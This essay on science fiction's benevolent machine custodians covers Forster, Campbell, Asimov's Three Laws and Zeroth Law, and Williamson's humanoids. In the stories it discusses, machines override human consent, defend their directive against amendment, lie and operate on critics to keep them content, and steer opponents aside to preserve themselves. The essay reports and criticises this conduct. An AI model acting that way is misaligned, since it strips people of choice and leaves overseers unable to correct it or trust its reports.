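# Benevolent machine custodians in fiction: stories of AI that protects people by forbidding them risk

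## What a machine custodian is, and the stories that came first

Science fiction has a long line of stories about machines that look after people so thoroughly that the people lose the freedom to take risks or govern themselves. The machines act without malice, and they end hunger, accidents or war. The problem is how they do it and what they forbid. The idea is somewhat older than its best-known examples, which begin in the 1940s with Jack Williamson's humanoids, robots that protect people even from dangers they choose to face.

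John W. Campbell's 1935 story "The Machine" is set in the early twenty-second century. A single Machine has supplied the food and kept the weather warm since the 1950s, and most people spend their days lounging about or playing games. Tal Mason belongs to a small group of hobbyists who do things the old way. Some of them grow food in soil, and Mason has just built a propeller plane of 1940s design and refined the fuel for it. In the blogger mporcius's (2021) retelling, the Machine forbids him to fly it because it is too dangerous and everybody already has perfectly safe automatic air cars, which the Machine provides.

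A machine custodian is a fictional machine, or system of machines, that holds power over people and uses it for what it believes is their good. Campbell's Machine is one example. A custodian may be wrong about what is good for people, and custodians differ in how much they forbid. The superintelligent Minds that run the Culture, the society in Iain M. Banks's novels, hold similar power but forbid almost nothing.

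Rebellious machines and indifferent ones are both more common than custodians in fiction about artificial intelligence. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), robot slaves rise against their human masters, and by 1940, when Isaac Asimov was starting to write about robots, he regarded the creature that destroys its creator as a stock plot. William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer* (1984) includes a machine that does not care about people. A rebel might shoot Mason down, and an indifferent machine would let him take off and not notice if he crashed, whereas Campbell's Machine keeps him on the ground for his own safety.

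This makes a custodian harder to argue with than an enemy. Mason cannot complain that the Machine wishes him ill, and he would probably lose an argument about whether the aeroplane is dangerous. He has to argue that the decision was his even if the Machine is right about the danger.

### Paternalism

The Machine's treatment of Mason is paternalism, which means overriding or steering a person's choice for that person's own good. John Stuart Mill made the classic case against it in *On Liberty* (1859). He held that society may compel an adult in order to prevent harm to other people. The adult's own good, physical or moral, is a reason to argue or plead with him, but never a sufficient reason to force him.

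Mill tested the rule on a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn him, a bystander may seize him, because the man does not want to fall into the river. If the bridge is only risky, and the man knows it, the bystander should warn him and let him go, since nobody else can judge whether his reason for crossing is worth the danger. Mason is in the second position, because he built the aeroplane and knows its risks. The Machine grounds him because he might break his own neck when a safer vehicle is available. Mill would object to that reason, but he could have no objection in principle to grounding Mason because he might crash into somebody's house.

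Mill's distinction between risks to oneself and risks to others is not clear-cut. A pilot who dies may leave a family behind, and a custodian trying to respect Mill could describe nearly any risk as a risk to somebody else. Mill saw this difficulty and answered that the effect on others counts only when a person breaks a definite duty to them, as when a man's recklessness leaves his children unfed. Under that rule, a custodian could forbid fewer risks for the sake of others, but it could still forbid some.

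He also exempted children from the rule, which helps show what is odd about custodians. In The New Atlantis' *The Problem with ‘Friendly’ Artificial Intelligence*, an essay sceptical of attempts to build reliably kind machines, a robot is babysitting a child who asks for ice cream. The robot knows the risks of fat and sugar, but also those of too little fat, and it can see that the child is sad. If the child starts eating without permission, the robot has to decide whether to intervene and with how much force. Then the child wants to climb a tree, which could hurt him but may also be vital to his development. The essay argues that better prediction will not settle such cases, because someone still has to decide how to weigh a broken arm against a bolder child. Human babysitters face the same problem, and most people accept that they must sometimes say no. A machine custodian takes the babysitter's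 position towards adults, usually all of them at once, and no one returns to take over from it.

### The Three Laws of Robotics

Asimov's Three Laws are the most famous rules in fiction for keeping machines safe, and much of the later custodian tradition either uses them or quarrels with them. The New Atlantis sets them out in order of rank:

1. A robot may not injure a human being, and it may not, "through inaction, allow a human being to come to harm."
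2. Orders from people bind a robot, unless obeying them would break the First Law.
3. It must also keep itself in existence, but only so far as the first two Laws allow.

The Laws came out of a conversation on 23 December 1940 between Asimov, who was twenty, and Campbell, who edited the magazine *Astounding Science-Fiction*. Asimov credited Campbell, but Campbell replied that Asimov already had the Laws in his head and only needed to state them. A friend of Asimov's later suggested that the two men had produced them together, and Asimov gladly adopted that account. All three Laws first appeared together in his story "Runaround" (1942). He used their gaps and contradictions as sources of plots, and never meant the Laws as an engineering specification.

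The words "through inaction" matter most for stories about custodians, because they turn the First Law from a ban on harming people into a duty to prevent harm. A robot that stands still in a corner would satisfy the ban, but it breaches the duty whenever someone in the room is about to get hurt. Asimov said that he took the clause from Arthur Hugh Clough's poem "The Latest Decalogue", a satire in which the commandment against killing adds that one need not strive "officiously to keep alive". Clough was mocking people who keep the letter of a commandment and let others die. Asimov's clause closed that loophole, and the trouble with the machines in later stories is more or less that they are officious.

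The First Law in Isaac Asimov's robot stories includes a clause that forbids robots to let humans come to harm through inaction. His story "Little Lost Robot" shows that a robot bound by this clause cannot let a competent adult take a small, familiar risk. People in the story work near radiation that is reasonably safe for them for a limited time but ruins a robot's brain. Robots keep rushing in to rescue workers who are in no actual danger, because a human "might forget to leave" in time, and the radiation destroys the robots. Their makers therefore build several robots with only the first half of the law, the ban on doing harm. These robots leave the workers alone, but one of them could drop a heavy weight above a man's head, knowing it was quick enough to catch it, and then decide not to catch it and let him die.

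The First Law also lacks Mill's distinction between harm to oneself and harm to others. It covers any harm to a human being, whoever causes it, so a robot has the same duty to stop a man from injuring himself as to stop him from injuring his neighbour.

The second important feature is the ranking of the Laws. Suppose Mason owned an Asimov robot and ordered it to stand aside while he took off. If the aeroplane crashed, the robot would have allowed a human being to come to harm through inaction, so the First Law overrides the Second Law's demand for obedience. Mason could add that he knows the odds and accepts them, but the Laws make no exception for consent. They also set no threshold for how likely or serious a harm must be. Read literally, they give the prevention of harm absolute priority over every other aim, however little is at stake. Obedience, which was supposed to keep people in charge,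 therefore fails exactly when a person and a robot disagree about danger.

Asimov's robots sometimes weigh the Three Laws against each other instead of following them in strict order. In "Runaround", a robot on Mercury circles a pool of selenium because a casually given order balances its unusually strong instinct for self-preservation. This could not happen if the Second Law (obedience) strictly outranked the Third (self-preservation). Later writers tended to treat the ranking as strict.

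Another worry is that the Laws might work too well. The New Atlantis cites a criticism by the AI theorist J. Storrs Hall that robots charged with protecting individual people could expand their task, through "mission creep", to protecting humanity as a whole. Asimov eventually wrote that step into his fiction as a Zeroth Law, ranked above the other three.

### Two machines before the Laws

People can lose much the same freedoms to a machine that has no wish to protect them. In *The Machine Stops*, Forster (1909) imagines humanity living underground, each person in a separate small hexagonal room. The central character, Vashti, has buttons for food, clothing, music, literature and a hot bath, and she knows several thousand people, almost all through a screen. She owns one book, the Book of the Machine, which gives the right button for every contingency, and she kisses it when she is alone.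 Her bed is too big for her, but she cannot have another because beds are the same size all over the world and an alternative would require vast alterations to the Machine.

Her son Kuno wants to see the surface. He could go legally, with a permit and a respirator, but he wants to find his own way. He trains by holding a pillow at arm's length until he is strong enough, then climbs an old ventilation shaft and comes out on a hillside in Wessex. There the Mending Apparatus, a mass of long white worms that repairs the Machine, finds him and drags him back down. The authorities threaten him with Homelessness, which means expulsion into the outer air, which everyone believes is fatal. Some years later they abolish respirators altogether. Most people accept this quietly, though a few lecturers complain that they can no longer study their subjects.

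Forster's story is an early study of exit, a person's real ability to leave a custodian's care and live without it. Kuno's society prevents people from leaving in several ways. It has removed the equipment they would need and taught them that the outside is fatal and slightly improper. It also kills, at birth, infants who seem likely to grow too strong. The narrator justifies these killings as a kindness, since an athlete would only have pined for trees to climb and rivers to bathe in. The story savagely parodies paternalism by showing a system that first decides what life people will lead and then kills, for their own good, anyone who would be unhappy in it.

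Yet the Machine itself has no plan for anyone. A human Central Committee announces the new rules, and the narrator adds that the Committee no more causes these changes than kings caused wars. Each technician understands part of the Machine, and nobody understands the whole. Kuno complains that the Machine proceeds, "but not to our goal", and that it would let people die if it could run without them. Even the rule that looks most protective can hardly be for the good of the pilots it covers. Pilots once raced westward to keep up with the sun, and after some horrible accidents the Committee of the Machine outlawed the attempt on pain of Homelessness, which is a death sentence.

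Forster's Machine falls just outside the definition of a custodian, but his story shows that dependence can take people's freedom even without benevolence. It also shows that dependence is physically dangerous. When the music develops a fault and the bathwater begins to stink, people complain and then get used to it. They cannot get used to the beds failing to appear, but by then the Mending Apparatus needs mending too. Finally the communication system stops, followed by the light and the air, and the underground population dies. Kuno, dying with his mother, tells her that he has met people living on the surface, hidden in the mist and the ferns. If he is right, some people could have left all along.

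Campbell's "The Machine" starts from a similar population and gives it a machine that does care. According to Telltale Books' *The Machine*, the story appeared in *Astounding* in February 1935 under the pen name Don A. Stuart. One day the air cars, food dispensers and televisors stop all over the world, and the Machine explains why. Builders on a distant planet made it long ago and commanded it to improve people's lives. It took over their government, their economy and all their work. Over many generations they forgot how to do anything and began to worship it. The Machine concluded that its care was making them worse, so it left to make them learn again. On Earth it has wiped out disease and run everything since the 1950s, and now it sees the same decline beginning. It tells its listeners that the race will survive even if many individuals die and that the hobbyists know how to grow food,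 then leaves to look for another planet to help.

Most people then turn savage, and some turn to cannibalism. Mason and a minority who have educated themselves flee north to an abandoned city, repair what twentieth-century machinery they can find, and hold off raiders from the south. After a few generations their descendants drift south, where food hangs on the trees, and they too stop working and thinking. They worship the memory of the Machine under the name "Gaht". mporcius finds this ending odd after so much praise of clever, industrious people. It also weakens the case for the Machine's decision, which let a great many people die for a recovery that did not last. In a sequel set three thousand years later, aliens enslave a human race that has gone soft in a garden world.

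The Machine's departure is also the story's largest act of paternalism. It had already overridden Mason's choice for his own good by grounding him, and now it overrides everyone's because it judges that leaving will strengthen the race in the long run. It asks no one first, and it never considers letting Mason fly while staying to help the people who want help.

Nearly six years later, Campbell helped Asimov put into words a First Law that would have made this ending impossible. The Machine expects people to die when it leaves. Under the First Law, leaving would count as allowing human beings to come to harm through inaction, and the Law makes no exception for the Machine's reason, that too much care was harming people.

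## Jack Williamson's humanoids

Unlike Campbell's Machine, which leaves when it decides that its care is doing harm, Jack Williamson's humanoids never leave. They are small, graceful black robots that follow a single rule, the Prime Directive, "To Serve and Obey, and Guard Men from Harm". Williamson introduced them in the novelette "With Folded Hands", which Campbell published in the July 1947 issue of *Astounding Science Fiction* and Moskowitz later reprinted in *Doorway Into Time*. Schlock Value's *"With Folded Hands" by Jack Williamson* (2021), citing a science fiction encyclopedia, credits the story with the genre's first use of the phrase "Prime Directive", which *Star Trek* later made famous for a different rule. Professional science fiction writers voted the novelette into the anthology *Science Fiction Hall of Fame, Volume Two*.

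### The takeover of Two Rivers

Underhill sells household androids in the small town of Two Rivers. They are big, clumsy machines that will clear an untouched dinner off the table unless someone tells them, slowly, to stop. Walking home one afternoon, he finds a gleaming new building on a previously vacant block, the local agency of the Humanoid Institute. It has no human staff because the humanoids sell themselves. One of them hands him a booklet of before-and-after pictures, in which a woman stoops over a stove and then lounges while a humanoid serves her. The last page is an order form for a free home trial. As he leaves, the humanoid calls after him that it is time to discuss the liquidation of his business.

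The next morning in his office, a humanoid asks him to sign his property over to the Institute in exchange for its service. It explains that this is the most efficient way the humanoids have found to control and liquidate private companies. When he refuses, it answers, without threatening him, that he has no choice because people no longer need to look after themselves. It suggests that he consult his lawyer and mentions that the Institute is depositing money at the bank to cover its local debts.

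By evening his business is nearly ruined. One of his salesmen quits because his new humanoid has told him he need not work any more. A customer wants a refund for an android that does everything the guarantee promised, because she has seen something better. The bank calls in his loans. Humanoids deliver his next shipment of androids, because the trucking company has already signed itself over to them. Nobody has forced these people to do anything, and most of them are behaving sensibly.

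Driving home in a fury, Underhill runs a stop light and is caught by a police officer who is a humanoid on temporary loan to the force. Instead of fining him, it tells him that driving is too dangerous for human beings and that every car will soon have a humanoid driver. It adds that the town will need no police once every person is "completely supervised". The ban on driving is probably the easiest of the humanoids' rules to defend, since Underhill has just put other people at risk and Mill allowed compulsion only to prevent harm to others. The plan for complete supervision is not limited to that purpose.

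Another humanoid opens Underhill's kitchen door. His wife, Aurora, has accepted the free trial, and the machine says it cannot leave unless she asks it to. She doesn't want to, because it has cleaned the house, cooked, done her hair and given their daughter a music lesson. Underhill tries to change her mind, sees that she is about to cry, and gives in. More humanoids then arrive with truckloads of building materials. He wakes one morning to find that they have lifted the roof and added a second storey under it. The new doors have no knobs, and when he asks for one so he can get into the bathroom by himself, the humanoid replies that human beings do not need to open doors.

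He never signs, but it makes little difference. Humanoids now staff the bank, which petitions for his bankruptcy, and they assist all the judges and attorneys. The case takes a few days. He watches a humanoid drive a bulldozer into the walls of his agency. People receive the "total service" whether or not they sign, but a humanoid later urges him again to accept it, pointing out that those who sign get their full household staff sooner.

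### What the humanoids forbid

Underhill goes down to his basement to fetch some tools and finds the workshop locked. A humanoid steps out of the storage room and asks what he wants. As an excuse, he mentions his son's darts and some old exercise clubs, and learns that the humanoids have already removed them as dangerous. When he asks bitterly whether he may have a set of wooden blocks, it tells him that wood is dangerously hard and has splinters, but that they make plastic ones. The humanoids are taking away his tools too. They won't let him work the taps in his new bathroom, in case somebody tries to drown, or open a window, in case somebody falls or jumps.

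The humanoids bar Aurora from the kitchen because the stove is hot and the knives are sharp, then take away her needlework and the car. When she turns to novels, they take those too, because novels describe unhappy people in dangerous situations. They also take her sweets, because being even slightly overweight shortens life expectancy. Her ten-year-old son, Frank, has to give up his football, boxing gloves, pocketknife, tops, slingshot and skates. He runs away, but a humanoid recognises him on the road and brings him back to school.

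The sweets and the novels show how far a duty to prevent harm can reach when it covers even the smallest harms. The expected harm from one piece of candy is tiny and the pleasure is real, but the humanoids do not weigh the two. Like Asimov's First Law, the Directive gives preventing harm absolute priority.

The daughter, Gay, is in some ways a more troubling case than Frank, whose skates the humanoids have taken away. She meant to become a great musician, and the humanoids let her keep her violin and teach her to play better. Then she tells her father that she is giving it up because, however hard she tries, she will never play as well as they do. A humanoid that respected every human choice would still have had this effect on her, so lifting the prohibitions would not restore her reason to practise.

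The family's lodger, an old man named Sledge, has seen a whole planet under the same care. The humanoids there had declared most active sports too dangerous and forbidden science, because laboratories can produce dangerous things. They rationed alcohol, supervised sex and kept every possible means of suicide out of reach. Scholarship was legal but pointless, since a humanoid could answer any question. Sledge calls the resulting futility worse than war, crime, want and death, even though his own discovery had led to the deaths of most of the people on his planet. No other survivor of that war appears in the story to dispute his judgment.

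### Sledge and the central brain

Sledge knows all this because he built the humanoids. Sixty years earlier, as a young physicist on the planet Wing IV, he published a few pages of mathematics about the forces inside atoms. The military authorities cleared the paper as harmless, but it contained the basis for "rhodomagnetics", a fictional force that can make heavy elements explode at a distance, even the silver coins in a man's pocket. Several scientists abroad apparently worked this out at about the same time. The war that followed lasted less than a year and wiped out most life on Wing IV.

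Sledge designed machines out of guilt to rebuild the planet, and he implanted their commands so deeply that nobody could turn the machines to war or crime. Politicians and soldiers who wanted unrestricted machines made trouble for him, so he fled to an empty, radioactive continent and finished the work alone. He put all the intelligence into one brain, the Central, which controlled every humanoid. By then he trusted machines instead of people, so he also built the Central to defend the Prime Directive from human meddling.

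Sledge stayed beside the Central for years, content, until a man crossed the mountains on foot to shoot him. The man's hatred astonished Sledge, who had assumed that nearly everyone would be grateful. The humanoids overpowered the attacker and rushed him to an operating room. When Sledge next saw him, the man was grinning in bed and whispering that he liked the humanoids. They told Sledge that many people had needed surgery, drugs or hypnosis to be happy. He toured the planet to see for himself, then went back to rewrite the Directive. Years before, he had given himself an exemption that barred humanoids from touching him, entering a place where he was, or interfering with his freedom unless he asked. When he reached for the crucial relays, the humanoids ignored the exemption and deported him.

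In the flat above Underhill's garage, Sledge is building a weapon to start a chain reaction in the seas of Wing IV, 109 light-years away, and destroy the planet and the Central. The blast should kill nobody, because the humanoids have moved the population away and let no one come within three light-years. Sledge is hopeful because the humanoids can apply anything they know but cannot invent, and his device is new. Underhill helps him build the sight, using tools they smuggle out of the basement. When the weapon is ready, Sledge fires it. Underhill watches the humanoids building a roof across the alley and waits for them to stop, but they keep working.

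A humanoid breaks the lock, disables the weapon and cheerfully explains that the Central has a shield, which the humanoids developed from a device that Sledge's would-be assassin was wearing. They have known about Sledge's project all along and let him complete it because they need his process. Their power plants burn heavy metals, which are limited, and the process will let them run on light elements and serve people "on every world of every star". The humanoids cannot invent, but the two boldest acts of resistance in the story have given them a shield and a fuel supply.

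When Sledge collapses with a heart attack, the humanoid stands still. The danger to the Directive is over, so his exemption applies again and the humanoid may neither help nor hinder him. Underhill has to order it to call a doctor on his own behalf. Sledge, barely able to whisper, gives up the exemption, and humanoids swarm in with a hypodermic. The exemption is the closest anyone in the story comes to escaping the humanoids, but a man who keeps it can die beside a machine that could save him. Sledge gives it up when he can hardly breathe, so his decision is a poor example of free consent.

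The next day, Underhill visits Sledge in the hospital and finds him hearty and pink, with bandages over the back of his head. A humanoid says they have removed a benign brain tumour, which had made Sledge imagine that he was an engineer, that he had created the humanoids and that he disliked the Prime Directive. Sledge remarks that the humanoids are pretty wonderful, whoever designed them. Underhill realises that the humanoids have learned to lie to keep people content.

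On the way home, the humanoid driving the car notices Underhill shaking and asks whether he is happy. Underhill says he always knew Sledge was lying. He then says he has just discovered that he is perfectly happy, and tells the humanoid, "You won't have to operate on me." He folds his hands on his knees because there is nothing left for them to do.

### Why nobody can refuse

Underhill resists the humanoids throughout. He orders them out of his office and his house, refuses to sign, and helps build a weapon against them. He fails because of how Sledge made the machines and how they interpret their instructions.

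The Directive puts "obey" before "guard", but its wording doesn't settle which takes priority. In practice, guarding always does. The humanoids follow orders when they see no danger and override them when they do, even orders from Sledge, their creator. He had built into the relays an explicit command to respect his own freedom, and they honoured it for decades, except when he threatened the Directive. The humanoid that disables his weapon reminds him that this exemption is "subordinate to the Prime Directive", so it protects only the choices that the humanoids already consider safe.

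Resistance is also harder because a single mind, the Central, controls every humanoid. The unit that visits Underhill's office already knows his name because a different unit read the business cards in his case the day before. A human tyrant depends on thousands of guards and clerks, some of whom may take pity on a neighbour or accept a bribe. In Two Rivers, humanoids will soon replace every policeman, cashier and nursemaid, so anyone who appeals from one to another will be appealing to the same mind.

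The Directive's bad drafting might matter less if someone could amend it. Sledge made sure that no one could, and with good reason, since the warlords who wanted access to his machines hoped to use them to loot other planets. But this meant that Sledge could not amend the Directive either, once he had seen it at work and understood what was wrong with it. He could have kept a means of access for himself, but a warlord might then have taken it from him. Williamson does not suggest a design that would have avoided both dangers, and it is not obvious that one exists.

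The last obstacle is that the humanoids count unhappiness as harm. The Directive does not mention happiness, but they speak of people's safety and happiness together and treat unhappiness as a condition to cure. A person who objects to their care is unhappy, so they treat the objection as a symptom. When Underhill tells one that it is choking the life out of mankind, it replies that others have protested, "But only at first." The Central therefore has no way to learn that it is mistaken. Surgery turns some of its critics into admirers, and the rest learn to say they are happy, as Underhill does in the car, because they fear surgery.

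### Where the story came from

In conversations from the mid-1980s, published as *An Interview with Jack Williamson* (McCaffery, 1991), Williamson gave three sources for the novelette. The first was the atomic bomb. He wrote the story just after the Second World War, out of a general feeling that inventions made with the best intentions might turn out disastrously. Sledge's history fits this closely. He is a physicist who publishes harmless-looking equations that lead to the loss of a planet, and his attempt to make amends causes a second disaster.

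The second was a story he had abandoned, about an astronaut whose robot companion was physically superior to him because gravity, extreme temperatures and radiation didn't harm it. Looking at the fragment, Williamson felt how inferior people are to machines in many ways. A trace of the abandoned story survives in "With Folded Hands". On the poisoned continent where Sledge builds the humanoids, he wears armour and a breathing mask and still falls desperately ill, while his mechanical helpers are unaffected. In his notes for the finished story, Williamson described its theme as a perfect machine that would prove perfectly destructive.

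Williamson recognised the third source only much later. He spent his first three years on a remote ranch in the mountains of Sonora, Mexico, in a house with curtains instead of a door. His mother was afraid that he would get lost, or that kidnappers, scorpions, mountain lions or bears would get him. His father built a crib, and she kept him in it too long, when he needed to crawl. Williamson granted that she meant well and that there really were scorpions on the mud floor, but he said the experience left him with a "deep seated distrust of benevolent protection". He was frustrated by people he "couldn't hate" because he "loved them". The memory may explain why so much of the story happens at home, among toys and kitchen knives. It is weaker evidence than his notes of what he was thinking in 1947, because he interpreted these early childhood events as an adult, years after writing the story.

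Williamson did not mention Asimov's robots as a target, although some critics take the story as a reply to them. Stoddard's *Robots, liberty and the tyranny of “benevolence”* argues that science fiction works as a kind of dialogue between authors, and that Williamson was looking at Asimov's vision of robots "from a different angle" rather than returning to the older kind of story about hostile machines. The circumstances support Stoddard. Asimov had set out the Three Laws in the same magazine five years earlier, under the same editor. The Prime Directive covers the same ground as the first two Laws, and the humanoid that stops Underhill's car tells him that they cannot injure a human being "unless to prevent greater injury to another", which sounds like the First Law with an exception added.

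However, the obvious link between Williamson and Asimov would be Campbell, and Williamson told McCaffery that he wrote the novelette without consulting Campbell. McCaffery did not ask about the Laws, so Williamson's silence on them does not prove much. Stoddard's point accurately describes how their stories relate, since anyone who reads "With Folded Hands" after Asimov will see what a duty to prevent harm can do when it works perfectly, but nothing in the interview shows that Williamson set out to make that point about Asimov.

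### *The Humanoids* and the argument over its ending

Campbell wanted a sequel. Williamson's first version, "...And Searching Mind", began as a serial in the March 1948 issue of *Astounding Science Fiction*, and it came out as a book, *The Humanoids*, in 1949. The story is set about ninety years after the novelette, on another planet. Clay Forester, a government physicist, runs a secret project to build a rhodomagnetic bomb for a war his world expects with its neighbours. The humanoids arrive, end the prospect of war and close down his research. When his wife, Ruth, complains of boredom, they give her euphoride, a drug that leaves her cheerful and childlike.

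Forester joins a band of rebels with psychic powers, including Jane Carter, a girl who can teleport. They want to reach the central brain on Wing IV and amend the Prime Directive. Their wording, given in Monsen's (2007) review of the novel, *The Humanoids*, would stop humanoids from serving or defending anyone except at that person's own command, and from restraining anyone against his will, "for men must be free".

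The rebels' amendment repairs the main fault in the original Directive by putting a person's own wishes above his safety, but it goes much further than Mill did because it makes no exception for harm to other people. A humanoid could not restrain a murderer or an army unless the attackers agreed. Forester's planet was preparing for war when the humanoids came, and the amendment would apparently let it resume those preparations.

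Accounts of the novel differ on whether the psychic powers defeat the humanoids. McCaffery assumed they do and asked Williamson whether Campbell had inspired that ending. Williamson said yes. Campbell was interested in Joseph Rhine's experiments on psychic phenomena at Duke University, and Williamson read a couple of Rhine's books and was "halfway persuaded" for a few days.

The humanoids are building a second brain that uses the physics behind psychic powers, with help from Frank Ironsmith, a mathematician who has joined them. Forester and Jane try three times to destroy it and fail. Forester then learns that his new powers will not work for hateful or destructive purposes. He meets the humanoids' inventor, whom Williamson has renamed Mansfield, and who is now old, vigorous, kindly and at ease with what he made. Forester remains unconvinced, so the humanoids brainwash him. He wakes thirty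 years later with no wish to resist, and hears that Jane is in the Andromeda galaxy, choosing planets for people and humanoids to settle. The humanoids have clearly won, but readers disagree about whether their victory is a catastrophe.

Williamson originally planned a catastrophic ending in which the humanoids would acquire the psychic powers and use them to brainwash everyone. He would tell it from the point of view of people who had been "brainwashed into thinking they were happy". Much of that plan survives in the printed book. On this reading, Forester's contentment is no more genuine than Sledge's was in the hospital bed, and readers should distrust everything Forester reports after he wakes. Monsen finds the ending a "depressing ambiguity" and compares its effect with that of *1984* and Yevgeny Zamyatin's *We*, two novels in which the state breaks a rebel.

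The opposite reading is that the humanoids are right. Forester is building a bomb, and Wing IV has already shown what such weapons do. On this reading, people who have these weapons and keep their ordinary tempers will eventually destroy themselves, so somebody has to restrain them until they outgrow their aggression. The novel offers some evidence that the restraint is not meant for everyone. Ironsmith, who is easygoing and resents nobody, lives under none of the restrictions placed on the angry, frazzled Forester. The novel also supports this reading by describing powers that fail whenever their owner feels hatred. And the people settling another galaxy have more to do than Underhill, who is not allowed to drive his own car.

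Williamson had some sympathy with the premise. When McCaffery suggested that technology in the book advances faster than people's minds can adapt, Williamson broadly agreed that this was still his view. He thought evolution had left people with aggressive instincts, and pointed out that aggressive individuals now had nuclear weapons and might end the whole process.

The case for the humanoids is weakest where it relies on converts. Forester hears Mansfield's full argument and rejects it, accepting it only after the humanoids have altered his mind. Mark White, who led the rebels, is converted in the same way. Ironsmith is better evidence, because he is free before anyone has touched Forester's brain, but he is also helping the humanoids build their new grid, and they may be treating him well because he collaborates. The danger from Forester's bomb is real either way. It would justify taking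 the bomb away from him, but it is much harder to see how it justifies giving Ruth a drug for boredom.

Williamson told McCaffery that he saw reviews from perhaps fifty newspapers and that no two reviewers read the ending the same way. He called the ending "ambiguous and unsatisfactory", though in an earlier interview with Tibbetts, in *Wonder’s Child* in 1983, he had said that ambiguity was not really bad. He told both men that he preferred the novelette, which he thought had "said the same thing more effectively". He described a later novel, *The Humanoid Touch* (1980), as his attempt to work out an alternative to the ending.

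### The libertarian reading

Williamson's humanoid stories have particular admirers among American libertarians. In 2018 the Libertarian Futurist Society gave "With Folded Hands" its Prometheus Hall of Fame award, which goes to a classic work "with libertarian themes" (Locus, *2018 Prometheus Awards Winners*, 2018). The group's *2018 Prometheus Hall of Fame Award Finalists Announced* (2018) describes the story as a cautionary tale about a society under the control of "entirely benevolent AIs".

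Writing in the society's newsletter eleven years earlier, Monsen had compared the humanoids to liberals who have everyone's best interests in mind and wrap "warm red tape" around everything. He saw the same impulse in seat belt laws and dietary laws. But he added that individualists also like to imagine how much better off others would be if they read the right book. He also thought that many people enjoy being looked after, which makes life harder for those who do not. Aurora is an example of someone who enjoys it, at least in her first week with a humanoid.

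Williamson gave this reading a fair amount of support. He told Tibbetts that the humanoids were a kind of metaphor for society, which increasingly limits individual freedom as technology comes to drive it. McCaffery suggested to him that they could stand for anything protective that becomes constricting, from a seat belt to a family, and connected this with governments that protect citizens from themselves. Williamson answered, "Exactly." According to Monsen, Williamson voted Libertarian in the 1990s.

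But the takeover of Two Rivers is an odd fit for a warning about government, because hardly any government appears in it. A private institute gives free demonstrations, offers contracts, keeps its accounts in good order and drives a weaker competitor into bankruptcy through the courts. A libertarian could fairly object that a contract means nothing when the other party has already announced that refusal is impossible, and that humanoids were assisting the judges. Even so, most of the town had signed before anyone needed to use force. If the story is a warning about liberty, part of the warning is that households may give it up one at a time by buying an excellent product.

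Williamson also did not think that more freedom was always better. He told McCaffery that total freedom could be as hazardous as total control, to the individual and perhaps to the species, and that Western societies had endangered themselves by exaggerating individual freedom. He suspected that the future belonged to societies, like China's, that train children from an early age to sacrifice themselves for the state. He said he regretted this, because he valued the freedom he had in the United States and could see it disappearing within a century or so.

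## Isaac Asimov's Machines and the Zeroth Law

Isaac Asimov's Machines forbid nothing, unlike Williamson's humanoids, which tell people plainly what they may not do. The people the Machines push aside think they have had bad luck. The Machines are four enormous computers in "The Evitable Conflict", which *Astounding* published in June 1950 and which became the closing story of *I, Robot* (Asimov, 1950). In 2052, when the story is set, each Machine runs the economy of one region of the Earth, and shortages, unemployment and war are over. Nobody has to follow the Machines' advice, but almost everyone does, because it works.

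Then small things start to go wrong, though none of them does much damage. World Steel has produced twenty thousand long tons too much. The Mexican Canal is two months late, the mercury mines at Almaden in Spain are behind on production, and a food plant at Tientsin in China is laying people off. Deseret News (2026), introducing the story, describes the Machines as starting to "glitch", and Stephen Byerley, the World Co-ordinator, fears the same thing. Peace depends on people trusting the Machines, so he tours the four regions and takes his notes to Susan Calvin, who has spent her career studying how robots behave.

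### Byerley's inquiry

Byerley first suspected a fault in the Machines. Vincent Silver, research director at the company responsible for them, told him that they correct themselves and that no human could check them anyway. Mathematicians had designed a brain, used it to design a more complicated one, and repeated this for ten steps. Byerley also gave the Machine its own decision about steel, along with what had happened since, and asked it to explain the difference. It answered, "The matter admits of no explanation."

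The next possibility is false data. Hiram Mackenzie, who administers the Northern Region from Ottawa, explains that a Machine compares each new figure with everything it already has. It would reject an average July temperature of 57 degrees Fahrenheit for Iowa, because years of other records make that figure almost impossible. To deceive it, someone would have to invent a body of perfectly consistent false data, which Mackenzie thinks is beyond human ability.

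The remaining explanation is disobedience, and Byerley suspects the Society for Humanity, a small association of powerful men, strongest in the North, who hate being "the Machine's office-boy". Its members include five directors of World Steel and at least one man from Consolidated Cinnabar, the company that mined the mercury at Almaden. Francisco Villafranca, the engineer in charge of the canal when part of it caved in, also belongs, as does Rama Vrasayana, who ran an iodine plant in the Eastern Region that went into receivership. Byerley concludes that these men are ignoring the Machines' advice in order to discredit them. He plans to outlaw the Society and make everyone in an executive or technical post swear that they don't belong to it, and he admits that this will restrict some civil liberties.

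### Why disobedience changes nothing

Calvin tells Byerley that his plan will fail and that he has misunderstood what the Society can do. Whenever an executive departs from a Machine's advice, the Machine learns how far he strays and in which direction, and it adjusts its next answer so that his disobedience produces the right result. Suppose a steel director always makes a tenth more than the Machine recommends, and the world needs 110,000 tons. The Machine recommends 100,000, and the director makes the required 110,000 while believing that he has defied it.

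The method works only against a predictable opponent. If the director tossed a coin each month to decide whether to obey, the Machine could correct only for his average, and his output would miss the target every time. Calvin does not consider that case, but the Society's members are businessmen with settled opinions, who probably disobey in fairly regular ways.

If Calvin is right, the Machines intended the steel surplus and the late canal. They are not faulty, nobody has fed them false data, and they would have allowed for disobedience in advance. Her explanation starts from the First Law, which requires a robot to prevent harm to any human being. Because the Machines work for everyone at once, she thinks they have come to apply the law to humanity as a whole. Economic disruption harms humanity, and the most likely cause of future disruption is the destruction of the Machines. So they protect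 themselves by quietly moving their opponents out of positions where they could do damage. Asimov ranked self-preservation last among the Three Laws, but here it comes first because humanity's welfare depends on the Machines.

The damage to each opponent is small. Vrasayana works as an engineer at the plant that put his own out of business, with less pay and responsibility. Consolidated Cinnabar is selling out to a group of Spaniards. Villafranca turned down a junior post and left.

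Calvin calls all this a guess based on a lifetime's experience with robots, and the evidence for it is uneven. Vrasayana's case fits well, since Asimov does not show him disobeying anything, and the Machine let a more efficient competitor open in the same city without warning him, which surprised even the region's administrator. Villafranca's case also fits if he was telling the truth when he insisted that the Machine had given him a different answer the first time. World Steel and Almaden are consistent with either theory, but neither explains why a few thousand workers, whom nobody connects with the Society, were laid off at Tientsin.

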